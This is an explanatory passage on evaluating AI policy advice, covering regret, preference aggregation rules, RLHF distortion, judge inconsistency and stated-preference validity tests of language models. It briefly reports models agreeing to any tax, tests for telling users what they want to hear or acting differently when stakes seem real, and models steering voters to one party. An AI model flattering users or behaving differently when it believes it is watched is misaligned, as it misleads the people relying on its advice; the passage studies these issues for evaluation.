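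One way to compare options across scenarios is by regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same scenario. Suppose the council counts homes completed in ten years and considers two scenarios. If loans are cheap, developers build up to the limit. If loans are expensive, the quota of affordable homes makes option A unprofitable, while option B, which has no quota, still attracts some developers.

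| Option | Homes if loans are cheap | Homes if loans are expensive | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 10 | 110 |
| B | 200 | 120 | 100 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 280 |

Option A's worst regret is 110, because B would produce 110 more homes if loans were expensive. Option B's is 100, so a council that wants to minimize its worst regret chooses B. But if the adviser is right that there is an 80% chance of cheap loans, A produces 242 homes on average and B only 184. A has the higher average whenever the chance of cheap loans is above about 52%, so the council needs only a good reason to think the chance is higher than that, not a precise forecast of interest rates.

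An evaluator can use such a table to judge the adviser's reply. If the adviser recommends A without mentioning loans, it has left out the condition that recommendation most depends on. The evaluator can also ask the adviser for scenarios and compare them with those that builders and shopkeepers suggest, since a recommendation can look safe only because nobody included the scenario in which it fails.

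When the council picks the option with the smallest worst regret, adding an option it then rejects can change its choice. Suppose someone adds an eight-storey option that would produce 350 homes with cheap loans and none with expensive ones. Option B's worst regret rises to 150 while A's stays at 110, which is now the smallest of all the options, so the council switches from B to A. The result also depends on what the council counts. If it counts homeowners' daylight, C has no regret in either future.

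### Accurate forecasts and rejected recommendations

Suppose two advisers make identical forecasts about homes, rents, shop closures and lost daylight, and all the forecasts come true. One adviser recommends option A and the other recommends option C. Their Brier scores are the same, so their forecasting records give the council no reason to prefer either recommendation.

A good forecasting record is still valuable because it gives tenants and homeowners a reason to stop arguing about how many homes developers would build. Accuracy matters most where an error would change someone's choice. Suppose a tenant would support A with 150 new homes, and the adviser forecasts 300. She would have little reason to change her mind if the correct figure were 250, but she might if it were 100. The council can also take its forecasts from the adviser with the best record and leave the recommendation to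 people who will live with the result, but it then needs a way to combine what those people want.

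## Combining the preferences of stakeholders

Even if the council knows how tenants, shopkeepers and homeowners each rank the three options, it still needs a rule for turning those rankings into one decision. Combining rankings this way is called preference aggregation. An evaluator can use the result as a reference standard and check whether the AI adviser recommended the winning option. But different rules can produce different winners from the same rankings.

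### Scores from pairwise choices

AI developers usually collect preferences by showing people two replies and asking which is better. They then turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each option a score, s, and links the scores to the chance that a person picks one option over another:

P(A beats C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(C)))

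If two options have the same score, people choose each one half the time. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose the higher-scoring option, so if 60% choose A over C, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With more options, software finds the scores that make all the recorded choices most likely.

Suppose 100 residents each compare option A (six storeys) with option C (two storeys), and 60 choose A. In one town, 60 people would always choose A and the other 40 would always choose C. In another, everyone is unsure and has a 60% chance of choosing A each time they are asked. The expected gap is 0.405 in both, but the divided town has 40 firm opponents of A, while the unsure town may have none. The council can't tell the towns apart from one choice per person, but it could by asking each person several times, because people in firm camps would keep giving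 the same answer.

Developers often use the same model to build and rank AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit scores to people's choices between replies and train the language model to write replies that score highly. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models from users' choices between two anonymous replies. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a single set of scores fitted to a divided public as the preferences of a "mythical" user.

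### Voting in circles

Suppose the three groups are the same size and rank the options for the bus route like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | A (six storeys) | B (four storeys) | C (two storeys) |
| Shopkeepers | B | C | A |
| Homeowners | C | A | B |

The homeowners would rather keep the present limit, but if the street must change, they prefer A because it comes with a park. Tenants and homeowners prefer A to B, tenants and shopkeepers prefer B to C, and shopkeepers and homeowners prefer C to A. Each option therefore loses to another by two groups to one, even though each group's ranking is consistent.

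Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the winner. If the council votes on A against B and puts the winner up against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins. The Bradley-Terry model hides this problem because it gives all three options the same score, and so predicts an even split on every pair when every pair splits two to one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no clever rule can get rid of such problems completely. His theorem covers rules that turn the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

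- It produces a complete ranking without circles, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where they put C. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

Majority voting on pairs fails the first condition, as the bus route example shows. But the theorem doesn't imply that circles are common, that all rules are equally bad, or that a town can't make a reasonable choice.

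Circles can't arise if everyone's preferences follow a single scale, such as height, with each person liking an option less the further it is from their favourite. The homeowners break this pattern because they put both extremes ahead of the middle. If the council dropped the park from option A and the homeowners then ranked the options C, B, A, option B would beat both others.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. If residents rate the options out of ten, the council can add up the ratings without producing a circular ranking. But it then has to assume that a tenant's 9 means as much as a homeowner's 9, which no survey can confirm.

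### The Borda count

The Borda count uses rankings but does not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. In the example with equal groups, all three options tie.

Now suppose 100 residents vote, 45 of them tenants, 15 shopkeepers and 40 homeowners, with the same rankings as before.

| Rule | Winner | Result |
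|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | A | A 45, C 40, B 15 |
| Borda count | A | A 130, C 95, B 75 |
| Run-off between the two options with the most first choices | C | C 55, A 45 |
| Borda count after the council withdraws B | C | C 55, A 45 |

Withdrawing B, which had the fewest points, changes the winner from A to C. A supporter of the Borda count can reply that B's position is informative. The tenants put A two places above C, while the homeowners put C only one place above A, which may mean that the tenants care more. But the number of places between two options also depends on which other options are listed, so anyone who can add options can change how strongly each group appears to feel.

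Gölz and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry scores rank options in the same order as the share of comparisons each one wins, which is a form of Borda score. This holds when the evaluator draws the two options in each pair independently. A council that asks residents to choose between pairs of options may therefore be using the Borda count without knowing it.

How often each pair is shown can also decide the winner. If the council's app shows the 100 residents each pair once, A comes first. If it shows A against C six times as often as the other pairs, and everyone answers as before, A wins 355 of its 700 comparisons and C wins 370 of its 700, so C has the higher Bradley-Terry score. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

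### Protecting the group that gains least

Counting points lets a large group outvote a small one every time. One alternative is to compare the lowest rating each option gets from any group. In the earlier example of RAND's method, the lowest rating from the three virtual stakeholders was 3 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C, so B wins.

This rule uses only each option's lowest rating. An option rated 10, 10 and 5 would lose to B, even though two groups would love it and the third would barely notice the difference. The rule also gives groups a reason to exaggerate, since a group that rates everything but its favourite at 1 will always look like the worst off.

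Polis, an open-source platform for public consultation, uses a less extreme rule. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* that the software builds a map of opinion from the votes and uses it to decide which statements to show next. The software also sorts participants into groups that vote alike and ranks statements by group-informed consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement.

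Suppose 90% of tenants and 20% of homeowners agree with "Allow six storeys", while 60% of each group agree with "Allow four storeys". The Polis rule multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, so six storeys scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and four storeys scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Four storeys therefore wins under this rule, even if the town has twice as many tenants as homeowners and six storeys has more support overall (67% against 60%).

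The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the rule is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority". A small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if everyone in the other groups agrees with it. To avoid extreme scores from a handful of votes, Polis adds one to the number of people in each group who agree and two to the number who voted. If three members of a group have voted and all agree, the group's agreement rate counts as 4/5, or 80%. A group with no votes counts as 50%.

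Remesh, a platform the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, show that this can produce a different winner from multiplying. Imagine 70 tenants and 30 homeowners, and two statements that each have 60 supporters:

| Supporters | Tenants who agree | Homeowners who agree | Product (Polis) | Minimum (Remesh) |
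|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 tenants and 18 homeowners | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 tenants and 30 homeowners | 43% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Multiplying the groups' support rates favours the statement with equal numbers of supporters from each group, even though most tenants don't support it. Taking the lowest group's rate favours statements that the groups support at equal rates. Both rules are meant to find common ground, so a council that asks only for "the consensus option" hasn't specified which rule it wants.

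Blair and colleagues also describe a family of rules with a setting, p, that moves gradually from counting everyone equally to considering only the least supportive group. In the town with twice as many tenants, six storeys leads four storeys by 0.67 to 0.60 when p is 1. When p is 0, six storeys falls to 0.55 and loses. The council can't work out from the votes where to set p.

### How Polis draws the groups

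The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of rule. Suppose the 60% of homeowners who accept four storeys include everyone in one half of the group and 20% of the other half. If the software treats the halves as separate groups, the score for four storeys falls from 0.36 to 0.6 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.12. Another proposal that 55% of each group supports would score 0.30 with two groups and 0.17 with three, so it would rank below four storeys before the split and above it afterwards.

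Polis infers groups from people's votes rather than asking people which group they belong to. It fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement, reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map and looks for clusters. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that the standard method for making the map wasn't designed for yes-or-no data. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, says in *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to detect the groups.

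In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The software could report only two to five groups, whatever the real divisions were. It also builds each new map partly from the previous one, so Gelauff couldn't reproduce the reported groups from the votes alone. The organisers also wrote the opening statements and chose which new ones to accept. Gelauff recommends that organisers reanalyse the complete votes afterwards instead of treating the software's last map as the finding.

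Blair and colleagues split participants separately for each statement, into those who agree and those who disagree, rather than relying on one set of groups. They measure how much support a proposal has on both sides of each split and average the results over all the statements. In their tests, the resulting rankings were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's. The council's list of statements still matters, because a division that no statement covers can't affect the score.

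As with the Habermas Machine, people may agree on a statement only because it is vague or trivial. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a good measure should account for how much an issue matters to the discussion as well as how many people approve.

### The bridging algorithm in Community Notes

Bridging means looking for proposals that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts. Users write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the algorithm, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

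r̂(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and i(u) is how generously the user tends to rate. The last term is the user's viewpoint multiplied by the note's, which is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. i(n) is the note's appeal after allowing for the viewpoints of the people who rated it, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note. The software learns all these values from the ratings, so nobody has to declare their politics.

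The council could have residents rate proposals in the same way. Suppose the baseline is 0.3, no one is unusually generous, and earlier ratings placed tenants at −1 and homeowners at +1. Every tenant rates "Allow six storeys" as 1 and every homeowner rates it as 0. The model fits these ratings exactly if the proposal has an appeal of 0.2 and a viewpoint of −0.5, which gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for tenants and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for homeowners. If a four-storey proposal averages 0.8 in both groups, its viewpoint is 0 and its appeal is 0.5.

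If nine tenants and one homeowner rate each proposal, six storeys has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8. Its appeal is still only 0.2, because the model attributes the tenants' enthusiasm to their viewpoint. The basic cut-off for publishing a note is an appeal of 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), so only the four-storey proposal would pass. (The real system also applies penalties that pull all the values towards zero, with a penalty on appeal five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint.)

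Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm with surveys of Twitter users. People with different political affiliations found the notes it selected more helpful than those chosen by a simple supermajority. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied the method outside fact-checking, to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, with "agree" in place of "helpful".

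One weakness is that X places every user on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found at least two lines. The first separates left from right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second line, but 11.7% of those that caused the most.

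This doesn't prove that X wrongly rejected those notes. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some may have been less helpful, and the notes also had low appeal scores in the two-line model. But residents of the bus route could easily be divided in a second way, such as over whether they trust the council to deliver the affordable homes. If a proposal won over both trusting and distrustful tenants, a model that recorded only the split between tenants and homeowners would not give it a higher score for that.

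### A short list that represents everyone

The rules so far select one winner. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to write a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion. People describe their views in their own words, so they aren't limited to existing options. The model predicts how well each person would think a statement represents them, and writes new statements for groups with similar views.

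Balanced justified representation is a guarantee for groups large enough to deserve a statement. If five statements are to represent 50 residents, each statement is matched with ten people. Suppose ten shopkeepers would all give at least 6 out of 7 to a statement about limiting building work. The list fails if all ten are matched with statements they would rate below 6. It passes if just one of them is matched with a statement they would rate 6 or higher, so the guarantee is fairly weak for the other nine.

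The process builds the list by looking for a statement that some group of ten people would all rate as highly as possible. It adds that statement, sets those ten people aside and repeats the search among the remaining 40. Fish and colleagues prove that this meets the guarantee if the language model always predicts ratings correctly and always finds the best statement. Real models don't always do either, so the researchers test the two abilities separately.

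The researchers tried the process on abortion policy, using the written opinions of 100 US residents to produce five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements. Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. That is a good result on a divisive subject, but describing people's views well doesn't bring them closer to agreeing on a policy.

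A list of statements for the bus route wouldn't determine a height either, but an evaluator could use it to look for concerns that the reply leaves out. If the list has ten statements, each represents a tenth of the residents, so the evaluator can roughly estimate how many people an omission affects.

### How far pairwise votes can mislead

Gölz and colleagues measured how much benefit people can lose because a rule for combining preferences uses only choices between pairs of options. They assume that each person would get a benefit, or utility, between 0 and 1 from each option. A rule's distortion is the highest average utility any option could provide divided by the average utility of the option the rule chose, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with as little as half the average utility they might have had.

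In one version of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that someone chooses A over C depends on the difference between their utilities for the two options, multiplied by β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. Suppose β is 5 and a fifth of residents would have to leave town without option A, so A is worth 1 to them and C is worth 0. For everyone else, A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.1.

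The residents who need A choose it 99% of the time. The others hardly care, so they still choose it 38% of the time. A therefore gets 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about 50% of the votes. But the average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.08 for C. If a few more people vote for C, the council will choose an option with 40% of A's average utility.

The researchers prove that no rule can always avoid this when each person makes only one choice. With many options, the smallest distortion that any rule can guarantee is:

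(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. More voters don't help, because the votes don't contain the missing information about how much people care.

The Borda count can do worse than this limit, although its distortion is never more than the square of the limit, which is 6.4 when β is 5. A rule called maximal lotteries reaches the limit exactly. It picks an option at random, with the odds set so that no other option or lottery would beat the result on average. For the 100 residents who ranked the options in a circle, the odds are 20% for A, 10% for B and 70% for C, whereas the Borda count chose A.

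RLHF can do much worse because developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the pairs are chosen in certain ways. Nash learning from human feedback, which extends maximal lotteries to training, stays within the smaller limit.

These figures are all worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated pairwise choices from people's ratings of four coffees. With Nash learning, the group that lost most had an average distortion of 1.28. Their own method, which can give different groups different answers, reduced it to 1.08. People probably differ more over housing than over coffee, so the figure for the bus route could be higher.

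Giving each group its own answer works well when an AI system recommends coffee, but the council can't build six storeys for tenants and two for homeowners on the same plot. A lottery would be as unpopular here as in a decision market. The more practical lesson for the council is to ask people how much they care as well as what they prefer. Average utility is only one standard, and someone who thinks the worst-off group should come first would object even to a rule with no distortion.

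### Estimating benefits and setting weights

An LLM judge that assigns a single score to advice has to estimate how well the advice serves each stakeholder and decide how much weight to give each one. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that judges do both inconsistently. They wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people with conflicting needs, then reworded and rearranged each plan in 55 ways without changing its content. A consistent judge would have given all versions of a plan the same score.

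Changing which traveller came first moved one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5 with Gemini 3 Flash. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores for different orders of the same three travellers ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. For the better plans, scores varied nearly twice as much between versions when there were eight travellers as when there were two. A judge comparing two pieces of advice on the bus route might therefore prefer one because it mentioned tenants first.

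To find out how much of this came from shifting weights, the researchers asked Gemini to report each traveller's satisfaction and weight separately. The weights shifted between versions, but with eight travellers they explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. Most of the rest came from the estimates of satisfaction. Replacing the judge's weights with equal ones reduced the variation by a quarter, partly because equal weights average out errors in those estimates better.

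Zheng and colleagues' method, DecompR, sets a weight for each traveller before the judge sees any plan, then scores each traveller's satisfaction separately. It gives more weight to travellers whose needs are harder to meet. In their example, a traveller with many strict requirements has a satisfaction score of 0.40, and two travellers with easier needs have scores of 0.95 and 0.80. With equal weights, the plan scores 0.72. DecompR weights the travellers at 67%, 9% and 24%, which lowers the plan's score to 0.55 and better reflects how badly it serves the first traveller.

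The team also used DecompR to train a model to plan trips. On 650 new tasks, that model's plans scored 7.07 for the group's overall benefit, compared with 6.50 for a model trained with single scores from a judge. Fairness rose from 48.1 before training to 49.8 with DecompR, but fell to 46.4 with the single scores. The gains are modest, and the researchers tested only travel planning, where software can check prices and opening times.

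Separating the two steps is a good idea for policy advice too, because the council can see the weights and argue about them. But DecompR's own weights would be a poor choice. If three travellers start with equally demanding requests and one adds two more strict requirements, her weight rises from 33% to 58% with the settings from the example. A homeowner who learnt this would list more conditions to gain weight. The council should set the weights itself and try several sets, as it could with RAND's method.

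### Uninformed and strategic preferences

Every rule in this section uses people's answers as given, even if they depend on a mistaken forecast. The council can ask people after they have studied and discussed the issue, as a mini-public does, but it can't do this with the whole town. Discarding the answers of people who seem poorly informed would be worse, because somebody would have to decide who is poorly informed. An easier remedy is to ask for rankings under two forecasts, such as 300 new homes and 100. If someone gives the same ranking both times, their preference doesn't depend on which forecast is right.

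People may also misreport their preferences to get a better result. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that this is sometimes possible under any rule that picks a winner from three or more options without using chance, unless one person always gets their way.

Group-informed consensus is easy to manipulate by misreporting preferences. Suppose 30% of tenants and 90% of homeowners agree with keeping two storeys, which gives it a score of 0.27. Four storeys leads with 0.36 because 60% of each group accepts it. If a third of the homeowners who accept four storeys say they don't, its rate among homeowners falls to 40% and its score to 0.24, so two storeys wins. The minimum rule would still choose four storeys, because its lowest rate in either group is 40%, compared with 30% for two storeys. A larger group of dishonest homeowners could change that result too.

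Strategic answers can also make people look more united than they are. In September 2022, Community Notes began to reward users whose ratings matched the final verdict on a note and to restrict those who often disagreed with it. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and whether a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

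The researchers see this as evidence that people in the minority started to rate strategically. That is plausible, but Elon Musk also bought Twitter that October, which may have changed what people posted and how they rated it. The safest lesson for a council is that it should not reward residents for agreeing with the result. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more influence to people whose ratings the model can predict after accounting for their viewpoint, so that someone can always disagree with the majority without losing influence.

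### Choosing the rule

Choosing how to combine preferences is a political decision. *Computing Consensus* argues that when the technologists behind Polis claim that AI can help to save democracy, they also promote "a particular idea" of what democracy is. The product rule, for example, reflects a belief that a united minority should be able to stop a proposal. That sounds attractive when the minority is vulnerable, but in the corridor case the minority could be homeowners blocking homes for people with less money. If the council keeps the present limit whenever no proposal has enough support across groups, a rule meant to find common ground will favour option C.

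Residents could vote on the rule, but they would then need a rule for counting that vote. People often accept a procedure before they know whom it will favour, which is why councils settle election rules before the election. Agreement is harder once the options are public, because tenants and homeowners can guess which rule would help them. It would therefore be better for the council to adopt one rule for all its planning decisions than to choose one for this street.

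An evaluator can apply several rules to the same answers and check whether the adviser's recommendation wins under all of them, without deciding which rule is right. If it does, the choice of rule doesn't affect this decision. The choice does matter for the 100 residents whose rankings form a circle. If the adviser tells the council that residents prefer A, the Borda count supports the claim, but 55 of the 100 would rather keep two storeys than allow six. The adviser should say which rule it used and mention the 55.

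## Testing whether the advice responds to what should matter

Most of the methods so far compare the advice with something outside it, such as a panel's ratings, a mini-public's conclusions or the number of homes developers build. An evaluator can also compare the adviser's replies with one another, which doesn't require knowing the right height for the bus route. The advice should move in the right direction when the council changes a detail that matters, and stay the same when the detail doesn't matter.

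### Changing one detail at a time

An evaluator might send the adviser the corridor case as it stands, and then with one detail changed:

| Change | What the advice should do |
|---|---|
| Option A's quota rises from 60 affordable homes to 90 | Rate A at least as highly for tenants |
| Option A loses its park | Rate A no more highly for homeowners |
| Loans become more expensive | Forecast no more homes under A |
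| The three options appear in a different order | Stay the same |
| The street has a different name | Stay the same |

These expectations hold only if everything else stays equal. A larger quota could make developers build less, and an adviser that turned against option A for that reason might be right. The evaluator therefore has to state in the prompt that the total number of homes won't change.

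Language models often answer the same question differently, so comparing one reply to each version proves little. Suppose the adviser recommends A in six of ten runs with the smaller quota and in five of ten with the larger one. Two batches of ten replies will often differ by that much through chance, so the result is weak evidence that the advice moved in the wrong direction. A fall from 60% to 50% over 400 runs of each version would be unlikely to happen by chance.

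### Tests for goods without a price

Economists have a similar problem when they value things that nobody sells, such as a clean river. In stated-preference surveys, they ask people how they would vote on an imaginary policy that would cost them a certain amount. They have no market price to check the answers against, so they developed ways to judge whether the answers are credible. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes judging language models the same way.

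| Concept | What an evaluator asks about a model | Example for the bus route |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the task pose the intended question, and could the model be recalling a published answer? | Describe all three options fully and use an unpublished case |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers respond to what should matter and ignore what shouldn't? | Remove the park |
| Convergent validity | Do different ways of asking lead to the same conclusion? | Ask for a vote on each height, then for a ranking |
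| Criterion validity | Does the model act as it says it would? | Compare the ordinance it drafts with its stated priorities |
| Reliability | Do answers survive repetition and new versions of the model? | Repeat the question 20 times, and again after an update |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the set-up reward telling users what they want to hear? | Mention which height the councillor prefers |
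| Consequentiality | Does the model behave differently when it believes the stakes are real? | Mention that the council votes tonight |

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure behaves as we would expect if it captured what it claims to measure. It includes theoretical and convergent validity. Theoretical validity is the easiest concept to apply to a model, because it needs only a prediction about what should change the answer. Criterion validity is harder to transfer, because economists can compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay, but a model doesn't pay for anything.

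### Six models on the price of clean water

Alexander and Kling tried the framework on a published survey about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. The survey grades water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. Households vote on improvements that an annual tax would fund for five years.

The nine scenarios combined three improvements with three areas. The policy could raise all water by one level, bring the worst up to Level 3, or bring everything up to at least Level 2. It could cover the household's local watershed, another watershed of the same size, or the whole study region, which contains the home and is about 25 times larger than either watershed.

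The researchers put each scenario to six models at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year, and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. They repeated each combination ten times, which gave 16,200 votes (9 scenarios × 10 tax levels × 3 incomes × 10 repeats × 6 models). Each model acted as an adviser to a family of four and had to end its reply with Yes or No. This role makes the tests stricter, because an adviser that recommends paying less for a larger improvement has made a mistake, whereas a person who would pay less for it may be tired or confused.

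As the tax rises, the share of yes votes should fall. In the first round, which used six of the scenarios and an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year, which would cost the family $15,000 in total. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o voted yes less often as the price rose for the other watershed, but voted yes at almost any price for the family's own. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, showed a clear overall decline, with yes votes falling to 0% and 8% at $3,000.

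Alexander and Kling treated the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes as the household's willingness to pay. They then checked whether that amount moved as economic theory predicts:

- A household should value bringing all water up to Level 2 at least as much as bringing it up to Level 3. The only violation, by Haiku, was small enough to be chance.
- It should value its own watershed more than another one. The models passed all 33 comparisons.
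- It should value the whole region at least as much as the local watershed inside it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight.
- It should pay more if it earns more. The amount never fell in 69 comparisons, although many of the amounts at the highest income were somewhere above $3,000, where the survey stopped.

The two newest models therefore passed every theoretical test the researchers could score, but their valuations were still far from people's. The table shows estimates from a second method, a curve fitted to the votes, for bringing water up to Level 3 at an income of $75,000.

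| Area | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local watershed | $1,220 | $1,184 | $217 |
| Another watershed of the same size | $485 | $541 | $95 |
| Whole region | $1,058 | $1,747 | $207 |

On this estimate, Sonnet 5 and the people both valued the whole region at less than the local watershed it contains, though both differences could easily be due to chance. The larger problem is that, across all nine scenarios, Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times the human ones and Terra's about six times. The human figures are in 2021 dollars, but inflation since then explains only a small part of the gap. If a one-level improvement across the region cost each household $800 a year, both models would advise a typical family to vote for it, although people valued it at $300 on average.

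The human survey isn't ground truth either, since people may misjudge what they would pay. The models also gave inconsistent answers when the format changed. In an earlier round, the researchers asked the four older models for the highest tax a household should accept. Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted yes every time to a $3,000 tax on a household with a lower income. Letting Haiku reason before it named a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8.

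Haiku's 600 yes votes may simply reflect a tendency to agree. The prompt always listed No before Yes, and Alexander and Kling haven't yet tested the reverse order. They also acknowledge that a model could pass the tests by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, or by having learnt the expected answers from economics papers.

The income test needs care when the client is a council. A richer family can afford a higher tax, so it makes sense to advise it to pay more. But if a council added up those amounts to decide which river to clean first, it would tend to choose the river in the richer district. An adviser could pass the income test with either client, but many people would object to choosing rivers this way.

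### Forecasts that contradict one another

An evaluator can check the adviser's forecasts for contradictions as soon as it makes them, years before anyone can count the homes. For example, the chance of at least 200 new homes by 2030 can't be higher than the chance of at least 100. The chance that developers complete 100 homes and three shops close can't be higher than the chance that three shops close.

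Suppose the adviser gives a 60% chance of at least 100 homes and, in a separate conversation, a 55% chance of fewer than 100. One of the two must happen, so the chances should add up to 100%. Someone willing to bet at these odds would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if developers reach 100 homes and 55p for a ticket worth £1 if they don't, and would lose 15p either way. Taking 7.5 percentage points off each forecast gives 52.5% and 47.5%, which would earn a better combined Brier score whatever the developers did.

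The same kind of check works for options that the council will reject. Suppose the council is choosing only between A and C, and the adviser estimates a 40% chance of rents passing £1,000 if the council chooses A and a 70% chance if it chooses C. The adviser's overall estimate must then lie between 40% and 70%, however likely each choice is. If the adviser gives an overall estimate of 80%, at least one of the three figures is wrong.

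These checks can't show which figure to correct, and an adviser can easily pass them without knowing anything. For example, an adviser that gave every event and its opposite a 50% chance would have no contradictions of the first kind.

### Circular rankings of people in need

Advisers can also contradict themselves when they compare options two at a time. Pokharel and colleagues tested this by having three small language models judge which of two households seeking homelessness services in St Louis was more vulnerable, and which of two emergency patients in Boston should be seen first. The records covered 325 single adults, 698 families, 561 young people and a sample of 500 patients.

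The coefficient of consistency, on which 1 means no circular preferences, ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. In groups this large, it is roughly one minus four times the share of trios that are circular, so about 5% of trios were circular at 0.79 and about 2% at 0.93. Choosing by coin flip would make 25% of them circular.

When the researchers repeated the whole process, between 93% and 97% of pairs came out in the same order. The rankings were much more stable than those in *Street-Level AI*, an earlier study by the same team. The researchers had refined the prompts to make the answers more consistent, which may explain part of the improvement. On two of the four datasets, the Qwen model led in stability by only about 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1.

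Circles and instability need different remedies. A model that produced a new ranking every day and answered every question from it would have no circles, but its rankings would be useless. A model that always repeated the same circle would be perfectly stable. Collecting more comparisons should help when a model has few circles but its ranking keeps changing, but it won't remove the circles from a model that has many. An evaluator can find out which problem a model has by having it compare every pair among 30 cases, which takes only 435 questions.

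Some of the inconsistency may come from how the researchers read the replies. The models sometimes chose one household and then argued for the other, so the researchers used a second model to extract the final decision. In the published instructions, they asked it which household should get transitional housing, which is a slightly different question from the one the first model had judged, which household was more vulnerable.

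Circular advice can also come from following a principle. The majority preferences of equal groups of tenants, shopkeepers and homeowners can form a circle, and an adviser that always recommended whichever of two heights more groups preferred would repeat it. The evaluator should therefore ask for the adviser's reasons before calling it careless.

### Voting advice in Japan

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) applied the method of changing one detail to a live political question. In the week before Japan's general election on 8 February 2026, they invented voters who differed in gender, region and whether they lived in a city. Most of them also held a left- or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. They sent 36,300 queries to five models with web search and told each model to pick one of 11 parties. Two of the five were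 the same Grok model with different search tools.

Policy opinions, which should matter, changed the models' recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed them by 0.5 to 7 points. But left-leaning opinions steered all five models towards the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held the same views. For example, if a voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance of a Communist recommendation rose by 37 to 98 points, although the Social Democratic Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi also opposed the amendment.

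The pattern had exceptions. Wanting more foreign workers or a lower consumption tax raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by at most six percentage points. The clearest mistake concerned relations with China. In a newspaper's questionnaire, the Communists took neither side on strengthening ties, while the Social Democrats were in favour. Yet when a voter wanted closer ties, GPT-5 Mini became 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists, and Gemini 2.5 Flash became 42 points more likely.

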